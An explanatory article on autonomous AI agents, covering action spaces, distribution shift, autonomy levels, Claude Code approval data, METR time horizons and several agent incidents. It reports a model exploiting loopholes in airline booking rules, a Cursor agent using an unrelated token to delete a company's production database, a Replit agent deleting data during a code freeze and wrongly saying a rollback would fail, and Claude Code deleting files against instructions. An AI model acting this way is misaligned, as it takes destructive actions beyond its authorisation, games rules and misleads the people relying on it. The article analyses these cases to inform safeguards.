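# AI agents that use tools and choose their own actions: how autonomy and changing surroundings alter the risk

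## What an AI agent is, and why its actions cannot be listed in advance

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, observing the result of each one before choosing the next. Most agents today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. These models also power chatbots, which produce text for a person to read. An agent can use tools as well, meaning programs or services such as a web browser, a command line, a database or a payment system. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents.

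*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts with one of its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. The harness can also pause for a person's approval. The loop lets an agent try something else when a first attempt fails, so the person who sets the task need not spell out the steps. For the same reason, nobody can list all the steps in advance.

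### Rebooking a flight, one tool at a time

Airline customer service is a good example because researchers have built a test around it. *τ²-Bench* (2025) includes a simulated airline with a booking database, written rules and simulated customers, and *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the agent's fourteen tools. Suppose the airline has cancelled a customer's direct flight and the customer asks for another one on the same day. A run, which is one attempt at a task from start to finish, might go as follows.

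| Step | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_user_details`, with the customer's ID | Profile, payment cards, reservation numbers |
| 2 | `get_reservation_details` | An economy ticket for one passenger |
| 3 | `get_flight_status` | The airline has cancelled the flight |
| 4 | `search_direct_flight` | No free seats that day |
| 5 | `search_onestop_flight` | Two connections with free seats |
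| 6 | Message to the customer with flights and price difference | The customer picks one, names a card and answers yes |
| 7 | `update_reservation_flights` | The database holds the new booking |

No programmer wrote this sequence. Step 5 occurred only because step 4 found nothing, and a different kind of ticket at step 2 would have led to different steps. The airline's rules limit the agent to one tool call at a time and require it to get an explicit yes before it changes the database. But the booking software does not check whether a flight change obeys the rules. The agent must check this itself, so compliance depends on the model interpreting the rules correctly.

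A bank's standing-order program, by contrast, pays a fixed sum to a fixed account on a fixed date. When the date arrives, the program checks the balance. If the balance covers the sum, the program makes the transfer; if not, it notifies the customer instead. An auditor can read and test both branches and approve the program before it handles any money. The program may still contain a mistake, but the mistake would be in code that people can inspect. Such behaviour is pre-specified, which means that somebody wrote down the possible actions and their conditions before anyone used the system.

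*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) places rule-based automation and AI agents on one scale, according to how much of a task the designers fixed beforehand and how much the system decides at run time. Rule-based automation, at the fixed end, is predictable but tends to break when somebody moves a button on the screen it works with. An agent can look for the button elsewhere. That flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means an auditor cannot list the agent's actions in advance. Many products fall between the two. In most of the company deployments that Ali and colleagues observed, people had fixed the order of the steps and the model only filled in some of them.

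### The formal description, and a count

Computer scientists have a standard notation for the loop, which predates language models:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ, aₜ)

The letter t numbers the steps. The state sₜ describes the environment, meaning everything the agent observes and acts on. It includes which seats are free, what the database holds and what the customer would accept. The agent sees only part of this, through an observation oₜ such as a list of flights. It also has a memory mₜ, which for a language model is mostly the text of the run so far. The rule π turns observation and memory into an action aₜ, and the rule T determines how that action changes the environment, giving the next state sₜ₊₁. The sign ~ means "drawn from" and is used because the same action can have different results. For example, another passenger may take the last seat between the search and the booking. The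 fuller version in Ali and colleagues adds a rule for updating the memory, so that what the agent observed at step 3 can still affect what it does at step 15.

The π of a standing order is written by a person and fits on a page. An agent's π is usually a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the agent will respond to an observation it has never had before. The designer also has little control over T, because it covers how websites, other programs and people behave.

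Even a designer who knew every available action could not list every possible run. An agent with 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a thousand of them every second would need about three billion years. A million different test runs would cover at most one sequence in a hundred trillion. The airline agent's fourteen tools give about 8 × 10²² sequences over the same 20 steps, not counting the different dates, flight numbers and sums that can go into each call.

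There are too many sequences to list, so no one can review an agent path by path as the auditor reviews the standing order. Testing is still useful. Most of the 10²⁰ sequences are useless, such as asking for the same flight status twenty times, and a competent agent never chooses them. Test runs sample the sequences it does choose, so they are far more informative than the figure of one in 10¹⁴ suggests. If a million independent runs produce no failure, a standard statistical rule puts the true failure rate below about three in a million, with 95 per cent confidence, provided that later use resembles the tests. Designers can also exclude some harms without listing any sequences. If they remove one of the ten actions, such as cancelling bookings, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ sequences remain, and none of them calls the cancellation tool.

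### A sequence nobody had listed

The awkward cases are sensible sequences of permitted actions that designers did not foresee. The airline test produced one in November 2025. The airline's rules forbid an agent to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, so the test's designers expected a refusal. But the rules allowed a change of cabin on such a ticket, and flight changes on every other kind. Claude Opus 4.5, then the newest model from the AI company Anthropic, therefore upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents this as an insightful and legitimate solution that the test counted as a failure only because nobody had anticipated it.

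Anthropic was more critical in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanied the release. It described the model as exploiting loopholes against the apparent intent of the rules, and reported that the model also got the same result by cancelling the ticket and making a new booking for the desired dates. Both descriptions seem fair. The airline's rules prohibited changing the flights, which is only one method of reaching the outcome they were meant to prevent. The behaviour stopped once Anthropic added wording to the effect that no way of getting a changed flight was acceptable. A rule about outcomes can cover sequences of actions its author never thought of, but in this case nobody knew the wording needed repair until someone saw the loophole in a test. Anthropic also corrected these loopholes and other errors in the airline test's tasks and grading, and the model's score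 rose from 70.1 to 87.8 per cent.

The customer in this example chose the goal, a different flight, and the agent chose how to reach it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study of how the law should treat such systems, call the first kind of choice goal autonomy and the second solution autonomy. In their account, only the human user has goal autonomy, and the agent's actions can be unexpected because it has solution autonomy. They take the distinction from Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, who contrast autonomy in choosing means with the stronger condition of generating one's own goals. The distinction is harder to draw in practice because a plan has intermediate goals. Getting the customer out of basic economy was a means to changing the flight, but for one tool call it was also a goal that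 no person had set. An agent can therefore do things that nobody asked for without having any ultimate purpose of its own.

### How autonomy, tools and environment change the risk

Nobody can list an agent's actions in advance. This matters because autonomy means that a person doesn't check every action, tools allow the actions to have effects, and a changed environment makes tests a poorer guide to what the agent will do. If any one of these three conditions were absent, being unable to list the actions would matter little.

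Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a person approving its steps. Each approval is a chance to catch an error before it has consequences and before the agent's next step builds on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than thirty countries, warns that agents' failures can cause harm directly, with no opportunity for a person to intervene. Users grant autonomy by degrees. An approval protects only the interests of the person who gives it. The airline's customer must say yes before the agent alters a booking, but a customer with a basic economy ticket has every reason to agree to the upgrade route, and nobody at the airline is asked. Reed and colleagues add that people who approve a system's suggestions may in time do so without exercising judgement.

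*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much autonomy people grant an agent from how well the agent uses it. A company can give broad permissions to an agent that performs badly on long tasks, or closely supervise a very capable one. Test scores alone are therefore a poor measure of exposure to risk, because whoever installs the agent sets its permissions.

Tools let an agent's errors change things outside the conversation. If a chatbot misreads a date, it produces a wrong sentence, which the customer may notice. If an agent misreads the same date and then calls `cancel_reservation`, the customer loses a seat. An agent can repeat a search without harm, but it cannot undo a cancellation once somebody else has taken the seat, so a missing approval does more harm when the action is irreversible. Ali and colleagues single out the power to change the state of other systems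 as the reason an agent is riskier than a conversational assistant, because its errors spread into records and later decisions.

An agent's action space is everything it can do with its tools, permissions and connections. The airline agent has a narrow one, with fourteen named functions and one database, but many agents have far larger ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users can now easily obtain agents that control a browser or a whole computer, often with broad access to private storage or email. An agent with a command line can run nearly any program, so that one tool in effect gives it thousands of actions. To limit what a program can do, security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives it only the permissions its task needs. The rule is harder to apply to an agent because nobody knows in advance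 which steps the task will take. Miehling and colleagues note that tools define the information an agent can obtain as well as the actions it can perform, so each new tool expands both.

The environment matters because a test shows only how an agent behaves in the situations that the testers chose. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in a system's training or tests and those it meets in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) says that a system facing such a shift should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. Detecting poor performance is difficult. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings will do poorly on noisy ones but often still report high confidence.

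An agent's errors can compound over a run, because an unfamiliar observation enters its memory and affects every later choice. A program that labels photographs gets only one label wrong when it meets an unfamiliar picture. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a controlled setting in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*. They trained a language model on 6,050 examples of simple tasks with tools, such as looking up places and doing calculations, until it was close to perfect on tasks of the same form. Then they renamed tools, returned results as plain text instead of the structured data the model had learned from, made tools fail, and changed what a tool did while keeping its interface the same. For example, a function that had multiplied by 0.5 now multiplied by 0.1, and the tool's description gave the new factor. Agents trained by either of the two common methods, imitation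 of worked examples and trial and error with rewards, got worse to varying degrees. The model was small, at seven billion parameters, and the tasks were easy, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how much performance today's strongest agents would lose.

Ordinary websites change in similar ways. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested web agents on 355 tasks across three systems: GitLab (used by programmers to share code), Magento (online-shop software) and WordPress (a publishing system). The agents had learned reusable procedures on one version of each site. The researchers then kept the tasks and success criteria the same but changed the site, using a new version or theme, a rearranged page, or pop-up windows that blocked the agent's clicks. Success rates fell and the agents needed more steps. Pop-ups did the most damage, although they removed nothing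 the task required and a person would close them and continue.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes distribution shift as especially difficult for agents because their actions alter the environment and create feedback loops, and because the outside services they call also change. For example, an agent that rebooks hundreds of stranded passengers uses up seats that its later searches depend on, which would never happen in a test with one passenger at a time. A million clean test runs give statistical assurance only for conditions like those of the test, and the operator and the agent may both fail to notice when conditions have changed.

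### Where these ideas come from

Researchers had set out most of this before agents based on language models were in wide use. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but penalising each of the countless other things it could damage may not be feasible. They called this the problem of negative side effects. They made the same argument about safety rules in general. Programmers can hard-code a helicopter to climb when it gets too near the ground, because few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but this is unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid. They also listed distribution shift, with the example of a robot that has never met an office pet and tries to wash it with soap. In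 *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) objected to the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They treated agency as a matter of degree and named four traits that make a system more agentic: underspecification, or how far it can reach a goal without instructions on how; directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no person in between; goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective; and long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time. By this measure many factory robots are highly autonomous but not agents, because they work within the factory and affect only the product in front of them. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agents in use, found no widely accepted definition and adopted the four traits as its own loose one.

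### Three questions for any case

Tools, autonomy and environment each suggest a question about any incident in which an agent did something nobody had planned for.

1. What could the agent reach?
2. How long did it act unchecked?
3. How far did its surroundings differ from those its makers had tested or described?

An account of what an agent can reach has to include permissions and connections that its task never needed. How long an agent runs unchecked is better measured in actions than in minutes, because it can do a great deal in one minute. Judging whether its surroundings match those its makers had in mind requires a record of their intentions, such as their test reports or the statement of intended purpose on which European Union law relies. In the airline test, the agent could reach only a simulated booking database, a simulated customer had to confirm each change, and the agent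 operated within the test itself. Anthropic lost some points on a benchmark because of the agent's unplanned sequence of actions.

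## Coding agents: how users hand over approval

In the airline test, a simulated customer had to confirm every change to a booking. Programmers who use coding agents can decide whether to keep such a check, and many give it up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a well-documented case. It has a very large action space because it can read and edit a software project's files and run commands on the programmer's computer.

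By default, Claude Code asks the user's permission before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Each permission prompt shows what the agent is about to do, and the user allows or refuses it. This is cautious, but a programmer who must answer the prompts cannot start a large task and walk away.

Users can avoid the wait for approval by writing a rule that allows a type of command, clicking "don't ask again", or switching off the permission checks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active users of the command-line version had written such a rule themselves by June 2026. Nearly all the rules were broad. Some allowed any command, and most of the others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the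 checks off.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, a third arrangement, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The ordinary prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

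### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One is a set of Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Anthropic's models into their own software. The API data cover thousands of customers, but the researchers could see each call only in isolation. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves. Claude estimated how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and how much harm an error could do.

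For Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and holiday hobby projects gave way to narrower tasks at work. The rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so the researchers think better models were only part of the cause. They think users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

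As users gained experience, they also approved fewer actions by hand and interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

Claude classified 0.8 per cent of the calls in the API sample as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It identified at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, in 80 per cent of calls and some human involvement in 73 per cent. The 73 per cent figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

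The 0.8 per cent share still amounts to about 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample. If such calls occurred at random, an agent that made 100 calls in a run would have a 55 per cent chance of making at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). But they probably cluster, since an agent that writes to customers all day makes many and an agent that edits code makes few. This can't be checked from the sample, because nobody could link the calls into runs. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where people can often test a change and reverse it. Anthropic expects riskier uses to become more common as agents spread to other kinds of work.

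### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Suppose a programmer asks the agent to change how a website displays dates, and the agent tries to edit the wrong file. A new user sees the edit in a permission prompt and refuses it. An experienced user with automatic approval on notices the wrong file on the screen and stops the agent. Both make the same correction, but only the second counts as an interruption. Someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, so the rates of automatic approval and interruption can rise together without any change in how closely people watch.

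Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but the common reasons for interrupting were mundane. In 32 per cent of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The researchers do not list preventing damage among the common reasons. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more guidance. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Some of them may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

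Moving from permission prompts to interruption matters for oversight mainly because a prompt comes before the action, while an interruption usually comes after at least part of it. This makes little difference for a file edit, since the programmer can restore the old version, but stopping an agent does not recall an email it has already sent. Interruption also requires somebody to be watching, which is much less likely during a turn of 45 minutes than one of 45 seconds.

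The agent can make up for some of the missing oversight by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Most of these stops were about the work itself, such as a choice between two approaches. Only 11 per cent were requests for approval before an action, and the researchers caution that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In the API data, human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

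Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises governments not to require human approval of every action. The evidence comes mostly from programming, where a person can run the code to see whether it works. The researchers acknowledge that users may hand over approval more slowly, or in a different way, where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic also sells the coding agent, which is worth more to customers when it interrupts them less.

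### METR's time horizon measures something else

Reports on agents often cite 50 per cent time horizons much longer than 45 minutes. These figures come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and are easy to mistake for the time an agent works alone. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete in half of its attempts.

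METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

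P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, at h × 4^(−1/β). With β = 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 10 hours. The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

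Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second figure had a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long. The test's January 2026 version contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them.

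METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

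The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people timed would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92. Increasing the horizon by the same factor is also not equally hard at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

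The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how much freedom a user grants it. It stays the same whether the user approves every command or none. It also differs from the agent's own working time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Anthropic compared the five hours for Opus 4.5 with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns. It warned that the two are not directly comparable, yet concluded that users give models less latitude than the models can handle. The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly, because an agent working at several times human speed could do hours of human work in 42 minutes, and a 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave an agent alone. Data on Anthropic's own staff provide better support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks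 doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Success on a test may also be a poor guide to performance on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A manager who used the benchmark figure to decide how much work to hand over unsupervised could hand over far too much.

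### Five levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy to give an agent of a given capability. They distinguish five levels of autonomy by the role that the agent's design leaves to the user. In their example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

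| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Full control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the work | Can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks for expertise and preferences | Can pause it and request changes |
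| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision and delivers a finished report | Can read the log and switch it off |

A developer can therefore place the same capable agent at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly what an agent is able to do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) places reversibility on the agency side, because whether anyone can undo an action, such as a deletion, depends on the tool and how hard the action is to reverse, not on who approved it.

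*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The certificate would have to be renewed if the agent were given a new tool or a new environment.

However, their proposed test for the certificates blurs their own distinction between an agent's capability and the autonomy its developer chooses to give it. The test measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability. The tester first runs the agent with no help, then adds human involvement until it succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5, even if its developer intends it to ask before every step.

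### Whether the choice survives in use

Claude Code is evidence that autonomy and capability are separate, since the same model can run with approval prompts, in auto mode or with no checks. It also shows that users, as well as the developer, choose how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic set a cautious default, many users turned it off, and Anthropic then changed the default.

Both had commercial reasons. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Teams that adopt it may already have been more productive, so the mode may not account for the whole difference, but the figure still matters to a company that sells coding agents. One customer, Nuro, runs research agents overnight and reviews the results in the morning, which would be impossible if someone had to answer approval prompts. Another,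 Gusto, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of the prompts that they were switching the checks off entirely.

People who answer many similar requests stop examining them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task. They seem to give more thought to a plan than to one of many requests to run a command.

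In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The software behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these two figures come from different people and do not show how any one person's attention changed.

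The testers were working in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and had a reason to want the software to look better than the prompts it was replacing. Its data from real use also favour auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret than the test results, because flagged sessions are not typical and people who choose different modes may do different work.

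Even allowing for these weaknesses, the experiment reveals a problem with a scale based on the user's role. A person who answers every prompt without reading it is classed as an approver but does little more than observe. Feng and colleagues anticipated this, and list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions at level 4. A certificate confirming that an agent asks for approval would not show that anyone considers its requests.

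People might read approval requests if they saw fewer of them. If agents asked only before irreversible actions, and these were as rare as in the API sample (0.8 per cent of calls), a person would see one request for every 125 calls. The agent, or software monitoring it, would have to recognise which calls were irreversible. Feng and colleagues expect this to be difficult, and in Anthropic's experiment the software let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

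## A coding agent deletes a company's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent, Cursor, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was watching it work, according to The Guardian's *Claude AI Agent's Confession After Deleting a Firm's Entire Database* (2026), but the deletion took about nine seconds.

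### From a credential problem to an empty database

Crane gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the live (or "production") system where developers test changes before customers see them. When it found that some login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

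To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The agent looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, and says he didn't know it could also be used to delete stored data. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which held the production database. Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, along with the backups stored in it.

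The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

The data were recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the Sunday, and both men say the data were back within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab, in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen.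 The lasting damage was therefore a weekend of disruption, not three months of lost bookings. Many reports missed the recovery, including the Guardian's article, which was published three days afterwards and still described significant gaps in the data.

### Whose word the account rests on

Railway confirms the later steps. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and used it to delete a production volume. Crane is the only source for the earlier steps: the routine task, the credential mismatch, the search for a token and the unrelated file. A log of the Cursor session could settle these points, but Crane's post does not include one. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Leib's article contains no reply from either. Crane does not mention whether he had set Cursor to approve commands automatically, though nobody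 appears to have approved the deletion command.

Crane published what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the data, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Futurism warned that an account relying so heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis is not wholly reliable. A language model generates such an explanation after the event, in reply to an angry question, and the explanation may not describe what led to the action.

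The confession quotes Cursor's rule against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that records versions of code. The agent instead sent a request to a hosting company, so the rule did not cover what it did. The airline's rules in the earlier test had the same weakness, because they also specified a method rather than an outcome. A broader rule against guessing, apparently PocketOS's own, did apply, but it did not stop the agent.

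Secondary reports confuse who did what. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the agent as having been allowed production-level access, but Crane says the agent found that access by itself. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) describes Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, and Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor. Each of the four companies could have prevented a different part of the incident. Anthropic made the model, Cursor supplied the software and instructions around it, Railway controlled the tokens, deletions and backups, and PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it.

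### Permitted steps in an unauthorised sequence

The agent could read the files on the machine, the token was valid, and deleting a volume was a standard function, so the agent did not have to break into anything. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's system treated the request exactly as it would have treated one from a customer's deployment script. But Crane had authorised a task in staging and, separately, a token for managing web addresses. Together these let the agent delete the production database, which he had never authorised. A permission check could not catch this, because it tests whether a token allows an action and not whether anybody wants it.

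Four long-established safeguards would each have interrupted the sequence at a different point.

| Safeguard | What it requires | What it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can read only the files its task needs | Finding the token |
| Credential scope | A token works only for certain operations or in one part of the system | Using a web-address token to delete storage |
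| Confirmation before irreversible actions | A person approves the deletion through a channel the agent cannot use | The deletion itself |
| Separate backups | The command that deletes the data cannot delete the copies | The apparent loss of the backups, though not the outage |

Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane says that every token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, but Crane also objects to what it can do there. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production database. But a token for managing the live service's web addresses would presumably need access to production, and so could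 still have deleted the data unless it was also limited to one kind of operation.

An agent may be able to supply a confirmation itself. For example, Replit, another software platform, makes users type the word "restore" to restore a database backup. This slows a person down, but an agent that controls a browser can type the word too. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner.

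Railway chose to add a delay. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used did not. Now both do, and Railway also delays the deletion of backups, so deletions that used to be irreversible can be undone for two days. Unlike a permission prompt, a delay works even if nobody reviews the deletion carefully beforehand, as long as someone notices the loss in time. Crane noticed immediately, but a company might not miss an old archive for months.

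PocketOS got its data back because of the one safeguard that did exist, separate backups. But Crane did not know about Railway's offsite copies, and for more than a day nobody at Railway told him they could be used.

### Two similar deletions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin said he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no more changes. The agent then told him a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, later noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and so could not have guided him to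 the right method. Like the owner of PocketOS, Lemkin believed for a time that he had lost data that still existed, but in his case the false information came from the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a statement quoted by NDTV, and the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent edits the development database, but changes to its structure, including deleted tables, are designed to carry over to production when the user publishes the app. A mistaken deletion can therefore still reach customers, but only if no one notices it before the user publishes.

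In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), and the first ten of eleven repair tasks had gone well.

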